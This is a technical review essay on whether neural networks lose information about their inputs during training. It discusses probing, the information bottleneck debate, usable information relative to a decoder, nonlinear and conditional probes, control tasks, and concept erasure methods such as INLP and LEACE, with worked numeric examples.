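Kleinman and colleagues describe a small ReLU network in which such a loss is plausible. The input is a checkerboard with mostly red or mostly green squares, plus the colours of a left and a right target, which swap at random. The network must choose the target that matches the checkerboard's main colour, but it outputs only left or right, so it doesn't need the colour once it has computed the direction. After training, a small neural decoder recovered about 1 bit about the direction from the last layer, which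 has three units, and approximately zero bits about the colour. In a plot of the three activations, mostly red and mostly green checkerboards overlapped. Neither the decoder nor the plot can rule out tiny remaining differences, but a three-unit ReLU layer has less room for them than a wide smooth one.

A narrow layer can preserve all the information in its input when the number of possible inputs is finite. If two features a and b are each either 1 or −1, the single number a + 0.5b takes a different value for each of the four combinations (1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5), so both features can be recovered from it. Pooling with equal weights gives the average (a + b)/2, which loses half a bit about b because it is 0 for both combinations in which a and b differ. With continuous inputs, any continuous function from a two-dimensional region to a line must give some distinct inputs the same value.

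Continuous inputs can also make mutual information misleading. Suppose a network receives two independent real numbers and keeps only the first. The representation has infinite mutual information with the input, because a real number has infinitely many digits, but it contains no information about the second number. So infinite mutual information with the input doesn't guarantee that a given property survived.

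Some information is lost because of the model's design, and this loss is the same at every checkpoint. In a decoder-only model, the representation of "bank" in "the bank of the river" can't depend on "river", which comes later. It contains only as much information about "river" as the earlier words provide. If the design makes two tokens share an embedding, later layers can't distinguish them. Such losses limit what a probe can find, but they don't explain why its accuracy falls during training.

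Rounding can completely erase a feature that training shrinks only gradually. The 16-bit format bfloat16, which is common in training, has gaps of about 0.008 between neighbouring numbers just above 1, and half that just below. An activation of 1 + 0.001b, where b is 1 or −1, therefore rounds to exactly 1 for both values of b. An activation of 0.001b on its own keeps its sign, because the gaps are much smaller near zero. Whether a shrinking feature survives can therefore depend on what the network adds to it.

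Noise has a similar effect but works gradually. Suppose the network stores b as 0.05b and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is added. The best guess is the sign of the result. It is wrong when the noise exceeds 0.05 in the unfavourable direction, or half a standard deviation, which happens with probability 0.309. The guess is therefore right about 69% of the time. The information it provides is 1 bit minus the entropy of an event with probability 0.309:

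1 + 0.309 log₂ 0.309 + 0.691 log₂ 0.691 ≈ 0.11 bits.

Keeping the exact noisy value instead of only its sign would provide about 0.16 bits, because a value far from zero makes the guess more certain. Thresholding the value to its sign is a processing step that loses about a third of the information here.

The same calculation for other feature sizes, with the noise held at 0.1, gives:

| Stored feature | Best guess is right | Information after thresholding |
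|---|---|---|
| 0.3b | 99.9% | 0.99 bits |
| 0.1b | 84% | 0.37 bits |
| 0.05b | 69% | 0.11 bits |
| 0.01b | 54% | 0.005 bits |

Without noise, every row would show 100% and 1 bit. Accuracy also depends on how many activations carry the feature. If sixteen activations each contain 0.05b with independent noise, averaging them reduces the noise to 0.025, and the guess is right 97.7% of the time.

### Do networks compress their inputs late in training?

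The *information bottleneck* theory holds that networks discard information as they train. In this theory, an ideal representation keeps what is needed to predict the label and as little else about the input as possible. If training moves networks towards this ideal, probes for irrelevant details should lose accuracy because the activations no longer contain those details.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, reported that hidden layers can lose information about the input during training. Their networks predicted a binary label from 12 binary inputs, with all 4,096 input patterns equally likely. The hidden layers used tanh, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1. To estimate mutual information, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided this range into 30 equal bins and treated activations in the same bin as identical. In a short first phase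 of training, the layers gained information about the label. In a much longer second phase, the estimated information about the input fell. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed this compression to the randomness of training on small batches, and believed that it largely explains why deep networks do not overfit.

The true mutual information cannot have followed that curve. Tanh never gives two different numbers the same output, so these networks are injective for all but a zero-volume set of weights, and their hidden layers keep all 12 bits of the input's entropy at every step. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues made this point in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) and repeated the calculation with smaller bins. As the bins shrank, the curves approached a constant 12 bits. For continuous inputs, the true mutual information is infinite throughout training.

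Large weights alone can produce apparent compression. Suppose a tanh unit receives 0.6 for one input and 0.9 for another. Its outputs are 0.54 and 0.72, which fall in different bins. If training triples the weights, the unit receives 1.8 and 2.7, and its outputs are 0.947 and 0.991, which both fall in the top bin, starting at 0.933. The binned estimate no longer distinguishes the two inputs, although the outputs still differ.

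Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, found that whether compression appears depends mainly on the activation function. It occurred with functions such as tanh that flatten out at both ends, as the units entered the flat regions, but not with linear units or ReLU. It also occurred in training without random batches, so batch noise isn't necessary for it. When part of the input was irrelevant to the task, the networks compressed that part while they were learning the task, not in a separate later phase, and the total information about the input could keep rising in the meantime. A probe for an irrelevant detail could therefore lose accuracy even when the network shows no overall compression.

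To find out what the binned estimates had been measuring, Goldfeld and colleagues then added Gaussian noise to every hidden unit, both during training and afterwards, which makes the mutual information finite and dependent on the weights. Small amounts of noise hardly affected performance. An image network averaged 50 errors on handwritten digits without noise, 51 at a noise level of 0.1 and 2,200 at 0.5. In these noisy networks, information about the input fell in some cases and not in others, but it always tracked how tightly the representations clustered. As the representations of inputs from the same class moved closer together, the noise made them harder to tell apart. Networks without noise also formed these clusters, and the binned estimates had been measuring this clustering.

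One of their examples has a single tanh unit and four equally likely inputs, −3, −1, 1 and 3, of which only 3 belongs to the second class. If the four outputs are far apart relative to the noise, the unit transmits 2 bits. If the first three outputs are too close together to tell apart through the noise, while the fourth stays separate, it transmits 0.81 bits, which is the entropy of the class label. A probe could then still predict the class but could not distinguish −3 from −1. Without the noise, the unit would still transmit 2 bits, because the first three outputs would still differ slightly.

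Later work has not settled the dispute in favour of the original theory. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes conflicting results, including a study that found no compression in ReLU networks on handwritten digits and another that found it when the inputs contained irrelevant information. Much still depends on the estimator. In *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025), binning produced an interpretable pattern for one family of image networks, but a smooth density estimate did not. Clustering has held up better as an explanation. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) derives a bound on the superfluous information in a representation from the variance within each class, so the bound falls as the clusters tighten.

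The clearest evidence of real compression comes from networks with built-in rounding. In *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, Nothnagel and Geiger (2026) trained 375 networks in which the units of some layers output only 0 or 1, which keeps mutual information finite without added noise. They found that, with a test set of 10,000 images, the usual estimate of mutual information is reliable only for layers of up to ten units. In wider layers, nearly every image produces its own activation pattern, so the estimate reflects only the size of the test set. This casts doubt on several earlier studies of such networks.

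In a large majority of experiments within the reliable range, the information had fallen at least 25% below its maximum by the end of training. One ten-unit layer, which could produce 1,024 patterns, ended with an entropy only slightly above log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. Nothnagel and Geiger infer that it had mostly collapsed to ten patterns, one for each digit. The network classified 96.8% of test images correctly, so the digit accounts for most of those 3.3 bits, and almost none are left to encode anything else, such as the slant or thickness of the strokes. No probe of that layer, however powerful, could recover much about these features beyond what the digit implies.

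Compression did not reliably improve performance. Across network types and datasets, the correlation between the information in a layer and accuracy on new data ranged from −0.76 to 0.86, where a positive value means that more compressed networks tended to be less accurate. Nothnagel and Geiger point out that compression can remove either irrelevant information or information needed for the task.

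*Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) also reports the two-phase pattern in large language models, using checkpoints from the open OLMo2 family. In the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models, estimated information about the input rose and then slowly fell, while the 1-billion-parameter model failed to compress in the later phase. The estimator scales each representation to unit length and assigns it softly to nearby reference directions, a gradual form of binning. The paper does not claim that this gives the true entropy. If the injectivity theorem applies to these models, the last token's representation identifies the whole prompt at every checkpoint. The measured fall would then mean that representations are becoming harder to tell apart by direction at a fixed resolution, not that the model has strictly lost information.

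### Naming a resolution or an observer

Strict erasure therefore almost never occurs in the networks that most probing studies examine. The injectivity theorem holds for random initial weights as well as trained ones, so an untrained language model "contains" the grammar of its input just as fully as a trained one. Because the strict criterion gives the same result at every checkpoint, it can't explain why probe accuracy rises and falls. Strict erasure is also nearly impossible to confirm by experiment, because a failed probe gives only a lower bound on the information in the activations. Confirming it requires a structural reason, such as a unit that always outputs zero, or activations with so few possible values that researchers can count them.

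One remedy is to state a resolution, as in "erased at this noise level". The noise should be set relative to the typical size of the activations. Multiplying a layer's activations by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten leaves the network's output unchanged, but noise of 0.1 then obscures much less. Goldfeld and colleagues suggest choosing the noise level that gives the best performance on new data, although they sometimes had to use more noise to make estimation feasible. Choosing the level by performance makes it easier to interpret, since the network can evidently do its task without finer distinctions.

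Another remedy is to state who is trying to read the information and with what resources. Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, accepts that language models are injective on any finite dataset in practice, but counts a model as invertible only if someone can find the inverse with a feasible amount of computing, which he sets at about 24 hours on an H100 chip. He trained decoders to reconstruct a text from the last token's final representation. For a Llama model with about a billion parameters, the decoder identified 34.8% of the tokens in 16-token samples of varied web text and 5.3% in 512-token samples. In a separate 512-token test on smaller transformers, accuracy was 5.0% for a model trained to predict text and 4.7% for an untrained one. Nikolaou and colleagues recovered short prompts exactly, but their search algorithm uses the model itself and the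 activations at every token, so the result depends on the kind of access as well as the computing budget.

The observer's resources also include the amount of labelled data. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, point out that ordinary mutual information assumes an observer who already knows the true probabilities. Their observer instead starts with no knowledge of how the representation relates to the property and learns from a given number of examples. With very few examples, this observer overfitted and predicted worse with BERT's vectors than without them. The data-processing inequality does not hold for information measured this way, so processing can make information more available. As the number of examples grows without limit, the measure approaches ordinary mutual information, provided that the true probabilities are among those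 the observer considers. For an injective network, any differences between checkpoints disappear in that limit.

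## How can information be present but unusable?

An encrypted message can contain information that people without the key cannot extract in practice. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao et al., 2020) gives the example of RSA, which uses a public key to encrypt and a secret key to decrypt. Someone with unlimited computing power could encrypt every possible message and see which one produces the intercepted text. The encrypted text therefore has as much mutual information with the message's topic as the plain text does. But someone with neither the secret key nor that much computing power can only guess the topic.

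The representation (a, ab) is also a simple cipher that stores the key a next to ab, the encrypted form of b. Multiplying the two recovers b, but a linear probe cannot multiply two activations.

### Measuring information relative to a decoder

Xu and colleagues measure information relative to a *predictive family* V, a set of functions that each turn a representation into probabilities for the labels. All linear probes together form one such family. Let f[z](y) be the probability that the function f gives to label y when it receives the representation z, and f[∅](y) the probability it gives when it receives nothing. Then

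H_V(Y|Z) = inf E[−log₂ f[Z](Y)],

H_V(Y) = inf E[−log₂ f[∅](Y)],

I_V(Z→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|Z).

E is the average over examples, and inf is the lowest value that functions in V can reach or approach. The difference I_V is the *predictive V-information*, or usable information. It can't be negative, because Xu and colleagues require that V always have the option of ignoring the input, which a linear probe can do by setting its weights to zero. Unlike mutual information, it depends on which variable is used to predict the other. For example, if V contains every fast algorithm, an encrypted text is easy to predict from its plain text but not the other way round.

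When V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. A smaller family leaves at least as much uncertainty about Y, so its usable information is at most the mutual information if the family can reproduce the label frequencies. Without that condition, the bound can fail. For example, for one family based on linear regression, usable information is the share of variance explained multiplied by the variance of Y. Measuring Y in millimetres instead of metres increases that product but leaves the mutual information unchanged.

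Kleinman and colleagues use a practical version. They train a small neural network q to predict Y from Z on some examples, and subtract its average loss on other examples from the entropy of Y:

I_u(Z;Y) = H(Y) − L, where L = E[−log₂ q(Y|Z)].

This is the lower bound on mutual information from the previous section. To derive it, split the decoder's expected loss for a single representation z into two sums over the possible labels:

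Σ p(y|z) log₂ 1/q(y|z) = Σ p(y|z) log₂ 1/p(y|z) + Σ p(y|z) log₂ p(y|z)/q(y|z).

The first sum on the right is the uncertainty about Y that remains for anyone who knows z. The second is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* between the true probabilities and the decoder's. Averaging over all representations gives L = H(Y|Z) + D, where D is the average divergence, and therefore

I_u(Z;Y) = I(Y;Z) − D.

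D can grow and lower the score even when no information is lost. This can happen because no decoder in the family can read the new format, or because training did not find the best one. The score can also be negative, even when accuracy is well above chance. The straight line that correctly classifies three of the four points of (a, ab) has 75% accuracy but a loss of 1.44 bits, so it scores −0.44 bits. A finite test set adds sampling error, which can push a measured score above the true mutual information.

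### Usable information in the two-number example

In the two-number example, b has an entropy of 1 bit. Suppose the representation is (a, b) and a linear probe weights b by w and ignores a. Its loss is log₂(1 + e^−w), which is 0.45 bits at w = 1 and 0.01 bits at w = 5, and approaches zero as w grows. The linear family can therefore extract the full bit.

Given (a, ab), a linear probe computes a score s = ua + vab + c, and its loss is log₂(1 + e^−bs). Since b² = 1, the product bs equals uab + va + cb, and each of these terms averages to zero over the four equally likely inputs. The loss is a convex function of bs, so the average loss is at least the loss at bs = 0, which is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Guessing also has a loss of 1 bit, so no linear probe can beat it, and the linearly usable information is exactly zero.

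A network with two hidden ReLU units can recover b. The sum of the two numbers, a + ab, is 2 or −2 when b is +1, and 0 when b is −1. One unit can output the sum when it is positive, and the other can output the sum with its sign reversed when it is negative. Adding their outputs gives the absolute value of the sum, which equals 1 + b.

The table shows how many bits about b each family can extract. In the second column of results, no weight may exceed 10 in absolute value, which acts like regularisation.

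| Representation | Linear | Linear, weights up to 10 | Small nonlinear network | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a, b) | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |
| (a, 0.01b) | 1 | 0.07 | 1 | 1 |
| (a, ab) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (a, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With limited weights, the best probe of (a, 0.01b) still outputs the right sign every time, so its accuracy is 100%. It gets only 0.07 bits because it can't assign the correct label a probability above about 52%.

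### Why later processing can help a probe

Decrypting a message makes its topic easier to predict, although the plain text contains no more information about the topic than the encrypted text. Neural network layers can have the same effect. A layer that turns (a, ab) into (a, b) raises the linearly usable information about b from 0 to 1 bit. The mutual information with b stays at 1 bit, which is consistent with the data-processing inequality.

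The increase is possible because a linear probe after a nonlinear layer is a nonlinear function of that layer's input, so it lies outside the original family of linear probes on that input. An affine layer can't produce this increase.

Computation can also make information harder to use. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) discusses pseudorandom generators, programs that expand a short secret seed into a long sequence. If the generator is strong, no algorithm without the seed can distinguish the sequence from random numbers in a reasonable time. In principle, then, a representation could determine the property even though no feasible probe could recover it, but ordinary training has no obvious reason to produce such a representation.

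Because layers can make information more accessible, a probe may do best in the middle of a network. Choi, Jung and Watanabe (2023), in *Understanding Probe Behaviors Through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, found this in XLS-R, a 24-layer speech model, where linear probes for 76 spoken words extracted the most information from the middle layers. They then used the rest of the network as the decoder, fine-tuning all the layers above the one they were examining. This extracted more information than the linear probe at every layer. At the layers where they also tried a small neural network with 1,000 hidden units, it extracted more than the linear probe but less than the fine-tuned layers. They conclude that the later layers retain information about the words in a nonlinear form.

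The result from fine-tuning dropped steeply near the top of the model, where so few layers remain that the decoder is little more than a linear probe. The linear probe's decline in the later layers also depended on the labels. It shrank when Choi and colleagues kept only the more frequent words, which made the task easier, and probes for 99 speech sounds showed no such decline. Since the probes read activations averaged over time, part of the rise towards the middle layers may also occur because averaging destroys some information in the early layers but preserves it in the later ones.

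### What a representation adds to a baseline

Many probing studies compare a representation with a baseline, such as a fixed vector for each word that ignores the context, usually by subtracting the baseline's score from the representation's. If the baseline stays the same throughout training, subtracting it lowers every point on the accuracy curve by the same amount, so the size of the drop doesn't change.

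Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, propose a different comparison. One probe receives only the baseline B, and another receives both B and the representation Z. The difference between their losses estimates

I_V(Z→Y|B) = H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B,Z),

which is the usable information that the representation adds to the baseline. The representation loses nothing in this score if it lacks information that the baseline already supplies.

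Suppose the label consists of two independent binary features, c and d, and the baseline contains c. A representation that contains both features has 2 bits of information about the label. If training removes c, the absolute score falls to 1 bit and the ordinary difference from the baseline falls from 1 bit to 0, but the conditional score stays at 1 bit. If training removes d instead, the first two scores fall by the same amounts, but the conditional score also falls from 1 bit to 0, so only the conditional score distinguishes the two losses.

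Hewitt and colleagues found a case of this across the layers of RoBERTa. Linear probes, scored relative to the word embeddings, suggested that part-of-speech information decays in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that the decay is in information the embeddings already supply, and that information not available in the embeddings persists much deeper into the network. In ELMo, an older language model, the ordinary part-of-speech score relative to the embeddings fell from 0.20 to 0.16 bits between the two upper layers, while the conditional score fell only from 0.22 to 0.20. Conditioning did not change the trend for named entities or sentiment.

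These experiments compared layers of finished models. When comparing checkpoints, researchers should use a baseline that training doesn't change, such as the identity of the word. If they use each checkpoint's own embeddings, the conditional score can fall just because the embeddings have learned the property. A high conditional score also doesn't mean the representation is informative by itself. The product ab alone has no information about b, but a nonlinear decoder that also gets a as the baseline can recover the full bit.

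### Does the result depend on the choice of decoder?

If loss means a fall in usable information, the same training run can count as a loss for linear probes but not for nonlinear ones. In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) compared thousands of pairs of layers from image networks and found that two representations always looked more alike when the family of allowed maps was larger. They argue that there is no universal measure of similarity and that researchers must choose a family to suit the application. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing artificial neural networks*, likewise argue that probing studies should state their goals and choose the probe to suit them.

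Two networks with identical outputs can have last-layer representations that differ by an invertible affine map. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor argue that a good family of probes should give the same results for both. They prove that, among families that form a finite-dimensional linear space of score functions, only the polynomials up to some fixed degree meet this condition. Linear probes are the degree-1 case. Linear probes whose weights are limited in size fail the condition, as (a, 0.01b) shows.

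The theorem does not specify what degree is needed. Degree 2 is enough for (a, ab), but if c is a third independent feature, (a, c, abc) needs degree 3. The number of coefficients also grows quickly. A quadratic probe of 768 activations has 296,065 coefficients, so Lee and Kondor use a restricted version that adds a product of two linear scores to an ordinary linear probe. On a task that required comparing two tokens, this raised AUROC by 16.8 to 20.0 percentage points over linear probes in Pythia models of several sizes.

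A more ambitious answer is that the network itself provides the right decoder. Kleinman and colleagues call information usable if later layers can easily extract it. *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck* (2020) argues that information matters for generalisation only if classifiers in the same family as the final one can decode it. Similarly, in neuroscience, *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* (de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues, 2016) criticises researchers for asking what an experimenter can decode from brain activity, when the core question is what the rest of the brain can decode.

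### Can the network's own later layers be the decoder?

The later layers compute the network's usual output, not a label for b, so a researcher needs a way to get that label from them. Adding a new linear output and leaving the later layers unchanged gives a linear probe of the last layer. Its score is the same whichever layer the researcher starts from, so it can't be used to tell where the information became unusable. Retraining the later layers, as Choi and colleagues did, avoids this problem but measures what those layers could learn to extract.

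A model's layers can extract much less information than they are capable of extracting. In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) built a probe with the same structure as one of BERT's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. They trained it to predict a sentence's grammatical tree. At the best layer, it extracted 28.0 of an estimated 31.2 bits, while a more constrained version, similar to an earlier type of probe, extracted only 23. But when they used BERT's own attention weights instead, no single head came close to reproducing the tree. Several heads may each use part of the information, so the result does not show that BERT ignores grammar.

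Measuring usability by the model's own answers raises a different problem, because training changes the decoder as well as the representation. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock asked language models whether German texts came from a person or an AI. He measured sensitivity with d′, which is 0 for guessing and negative when human and AI texts tend to be ranked in the wrong order. On newspaper texts, linear probes reached a median d′ of 2.66, while the answers of the post-trained Qwen3-8B scored −1.01, meaning that it tended to rate human texts as more AI-like than AI texts.

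Post-training lowered the sensitivity of the answers in 14 of 18 comparisons, although probes showed little change in how the models represented the texts. By this measure, information about authorship became less usable. Answers about the truth of negated statements improved instead, while probes stayed at or near their ceiling. Adding 16 labelled examples to the prompt, without changing the weights, made answers about short chat messages reliably more sensitive in 8 of 11 cases.

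Early in training, probe accuracy can also rise before the network does anything with the information. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) reports that linear probes could extract the correct output for all eight of its tasks at checkpoints where the model could not yet produce it.

Even in a fully trained model, information may arrive too late for the remaining layers to use. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) studied two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the country where a certain author was born. Copying activations from a later layer back into an earlier one often produced the right answer where the model had failed. The paper proposes that the model works out the first step only after passing the layers that hold the knowledge for the second. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) suggests instead that the copied activations make up for weak recall in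 the early layers. On either account, the same activations can be more useful to one part of the network than to another.

A better way to compare checkpoints is to keep one version of the later layers as a fixed decoder. The researcher trains a simple map, such as an affine one, from the new representation to the old one and feeds the result into the old later layers. Almudévar and Ortega prove that any extra loss relative to the original representation, with the best map in the chosen family, is a form of conditional usable information. It measures how much information the fixed layers can use from the old representation but not from the mapped new one.

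But this test covers only the information those layers use for their own task. When Almudévar and Ortega compared image representations on 20 broad categories instead of 100 narrow ones, the representations nearly always looked at least as similar. A network trained on the broad categories could lose every distinction within them without increasing the loss of its fixed later layers. Detecting these missing distinctions takes a separate decoder trained on the narrow labels, which means choosing a decoder family again.

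## Does a stronger probe settle the question?

A small nonlinear network can recover b from (a, ab), where every linear probe fails. This suggests testing real networks by fitting a linear and a nonlinear probe on the same examples at each checkpoint and comparing their accuracy curves. A well-trained nonlinear probe should do at least as well as the linear one, because it can represent any linear rule.

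If the linear probe's score falls but the nonlinear probe's score holds, the property is still recoverable and only its format has changed. If both fall, training may have removed the property, but it may also have made it too small or too complex for either probe to learn from the available data. Both scores fell together in Kakati's image networks.

The gap between the linear and nonlinear probes' scores can narrow because training made the property easier to read linearly, which raises the linear score, or because the nonlinear part disappeared or became too hard for the probe, which lowers the nonlinear score. The gap in accuracy also shrinks when both probes approach 100%, whatever happens to the format. Scores in bits are less affected by this ceiling because they still distinguish confident answers from barely correct ones.

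### Building a nonlinear probe

The most common nonlinear probe is a *multilayer perceptron* (MLP), a small network with one or more layers of hidden units between the activations and the answer. A *kernel* probe works differently. It compares a new representation x with each training representation xₙ and adds up the similarities, with a learned coefficient cₙ for each training example:

score(x) = Σ cₙ κ(xₙ, x) + constant.

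The function κ is the kernel. One choice is the polynomial kernel κ(x, y) = (x·y + 1)². For representations with two numbers, it expands to

1 + 2x₁y₁ + 2x₂y₂ + x₁²y₁² + x₂²y₂² + 2x₁x₂y₁y₂.

This is the dot product of two lists of six features, so the probe is linear in those features. One of them is proportional to x₁x₂, which equals b for (a, ab). A *support vector machine* (SVM) is a standard classifier of this kind. Fitting an SVM is a convex problem, whereas training an MLP can get stuck at a poor solution.

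Another popular choice is the Gaussian kernel, κ(x, y) = exp(−γ‖x − y‖²), where γ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. Its results depend heavily on the scale of the activations. In (a, 0.01b), changing the sign of b moves the representation by only 0.02, so with γ = 1 the two versions have a similarity of 0.9996 and the probe can hardly separate them. Rescaling each activation to a variance of 1 lowers that similarity to about 0.02. But for 768 independent activations with a variance of 1, the average squared distance between two examples is 1,536. With γ = 1, the similarity between different examples is then almost zero, and the probe can do little more than memorise. If γ stays fixed during training, growth in the activations alone can lower the score.

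Researchers also have to choose the probe's size. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) compared probes with zero, one and two hidden layers on pretrained image models, and found diminishing returns from anything more complex. This suggests that small probes are enough for the visual properties they studied, such as colour and shape, but other properties may need larger ones. Pimentel and colleagues searched at random over depth, width and dropout, which switches off random units during training. They trained 50 probes for every estimate and kept the one with the lowest loss on validation data. A fair comparison of checkpoints needs a search like this at each one, because settings that suit an early checkpoint can make the probe perform worse at a later one.

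A probe's accuracy also depends on how much training data it has. In the study by Pimentel and colleagues, 0.10 bits of uncertainty about parts of speech remained for Czech, which had 1.17 million training words, and 0.76 bits remained for Marathi, which had 2,997. The languages differ in other ways too, but a nonlinear probe trained on few examples will often miss information it could learn to extract with many.

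The probe's score on its training examples helps diagnose a failure. A probe that fits those examples but scores at chance on new ones has overfitted and may need more data. If it can't fit even the training examples, either the classes overlap in the representation or the fitting procedure failed.

### Could the probe have learned the task itself?

A nonlinear probe may succeed by learning the task itself rather than by finding the property in the representations. A word's part of speech depends mostly on the word, so a large probe that can identify words from their representations could memorise a part of speech for each one. Pimentel and colleagues found that, in English, a probe given only the word's identity resolved 2.97 of the 3.61 bits of uncertainty about parts of speech, while a probe of BERT's representations resolved 3.38.

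John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed *control tasks* in 2019 to expose such memorising. The researcher gives each word a random label, the same everywhere the word appears, and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. A word's grammar doesn't help predict its label. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Suppose a linear probe scores 90% on parts of speech and 60% on random labels, while an MLP scores 94% and 89%. Their selectivities are 30 and 5 points, so by this measure the linear probe's score is better evidence that the representation encodes parts of speech.

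Pimentel and colleagues instead recommend using the best-performing probe available, however complex. Every probe gives a lower bound on the mutual information between the representation and the property, and the best probe gives the tightest bound. In information-theoretic terms, they see no difference between a probe that learns the task and a representation that encodes the property.

They also criticise the control task. Its ideal solution is a lookup table that returns each word's label from the training data and guesses the most common label for new words. If 10% of the test words are new and 80% of labels differ from the most common one, the table is 92% accurate. Choosing probes for their selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorising, although memorising words is a normal part of knowing a language.

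When probe accuracy falls, it makes sense to use the best probe to check whether the information survived, since a weak probe can miss it. But an ideal probe would give the same score at every checkpoint of an injective network, so a flat curve from a very strong probe reveals little about what training changed.

Control tasks help here if the researcher repeats them at every checkpoint. If the scores for parts of speech and random labels fall together, words have probably become harder to identify, and the change isn't specific to grammar. If only the part-of-speech score falls, the probe could still memorise a part of speech for each word, so the fall probably concerns what the context adds about a word's part of speech.

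The untrained network at step 0 provides another baseline. Its weights are random, but its activations still depend on the input, and a layer of random ReLU units can even make a product such as ab linearly readable. Suppose an MLP probe scores 75% at step 0, 92% at the peak and 76% at the end. The final score is no evidence that the network retained anything it had learned about the property, because the probe did almost as well on random weights. If the final score is 60% instead, training has made the property harder to read than it was at step 0. This could happen if the trained network maps inputs with the same training label to nearly the same activations.

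### Erasing a property from linear probes

Probes are hard to check on an ordinary network because nobody knows independently what the activations contain. *Concept erasure* partly addresses this problem. Researchers edit representations to hide a property from one kind of probe, then test whether other kinds can still detect it.

For linear probes, an exact condition is known: the covariance between the label and every activation must be zero. If a binary label Y is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, then

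Cov(Z, Y) = p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀),

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average representations of the two classes. Zero covariance therefore means that the averages are equal. Any linear score then has the same average in both classes, so the earlier convexity argument for (a, ab) applies: no linear probe can achieve a lower loss than one that gives every input the same score. If the averages differ, even a small weight in the direction of μ₁ − μ₀ improves on a constant score.

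The representation (a, ab) meets this condition for b without any editing. The guarantee applies only to the loss, so accuracy can still reach 75%.

*Iterative nullspace projection* (INLP), a method from 2020, removes the information that linear probes use to predict a property. It trains a linear classifier with weights w and subtracts each representation's component along w. It then trains a new classifier on what remains, and repeats until the classifiers do no better than chance. Researchers also use INLP in amnesic probing, which tests whether a model relies on the deleted property.

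INLP can remove too little or too much. Take the representation (a, b + 3a). The first classifier for b learns weights proportional to (−3, 1), which recover b exactly. Removing that direction leaves one number proportional to 10a + 3b, which can be 13, 7, −7 or −13. A second linear classifier scores 50%, so a researcher who looks only at accuracy would stop there, even though each value still identifies b. Another round would remove the only remaining direction and so delete the information about a as well.

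LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, reaches zero covariance in one step and changes the representations as little as possible in terms of average squared distance. For a binary label, let s be the covariance between the representation and the label, Σ the covariance matrix of the activations, and μ their average. The edited representation is

r(z) = z − s · [sᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μ)] / [sᵀΣ⁻¹s].

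The fraction has a covariance of 1 with the label, so subtracting s times the fraction reduces the covariance from s to zero. For (a, b + 3a), s is (0, 1) and the fraction equals b, so the edit removes b and leaves a intact, giving (a, 3a).

Nonlinear probes can't recover b here either, but only because the representation contained no other trace of it. If we add a third activation, ab, LEACE returns (a, 3a, ab). No linear probe can then predict b better than a constant does, but multiplying the first and third numbers recovers it perfectly.

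### Protection against one kernel

Real representations contain such traces. In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) tested this on words with a male or female bias, using GloVe, a model that gives each word a fixed vector. Before erasure, every kernel classifier they tried predicted the bias with over 99% accuracy. After linear erasure, a linear classifier scored 54%, but a Gaussian-kernel classifier scored 96% and an MLP with one hidden layer scored 97%.

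They then tried to erase gender in the feature space of a nonlinear kernel. A projection removes one direction from that space while a classifier learns to predict gender from what remains, and the two train against each other. This worked fairly well against classifiers with the same kernel and settings. Those classifiers averaged 59% accuracy with polynomial kernels, 69% with Gaussian kernels and 75% with Laplace kernels.

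The protection did not transfer to other probes. Whichever kernel the erasure used, the MLP still scored 97%, and a polynomial kernel with different settings scored 98%. Erasing with a combination of several kernels worked no better. Each kernel defines its own set of features, and removing a direction from one set can leave the property readable through another.

Part of the leakage may come from errors in a network that Ravfogel and colleagues trained to imitate the edit on the original vectors. They needed this network because an edit in a kernel's feature space does not directly yield an ordinary representation. Still, testing these vectors only with the matching polynomial kernel would have shown accuracy dropping from over 99% to 59%, while another simple probe could recover nearly all the gender information.

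### Matching whole distributions

Complete protection requires more than equal averages. If the representations of two classes have exactly the same distribution, no decoder can tell the classes apart, and the erasure is strict. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, pursue this goal with a method called LEOPARD. It projects the representations onto a smaller number of dimensions, chosen to minimise the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) between the classes:

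MMD² = E κ(x, x′) + E κ(y, y′) − 2E κ(x, y),

where x and x′ come from one class and y and y′ from the other. The MMD is small when examples from different classes resemble each other as much as examples from the same class do. With a Gaussian kernel, it is zero only if the distributions are identical. LEOPARD alone has trouble removing strong linear signals, so Saillenfest and Lemberger get better results by running LEACE first.

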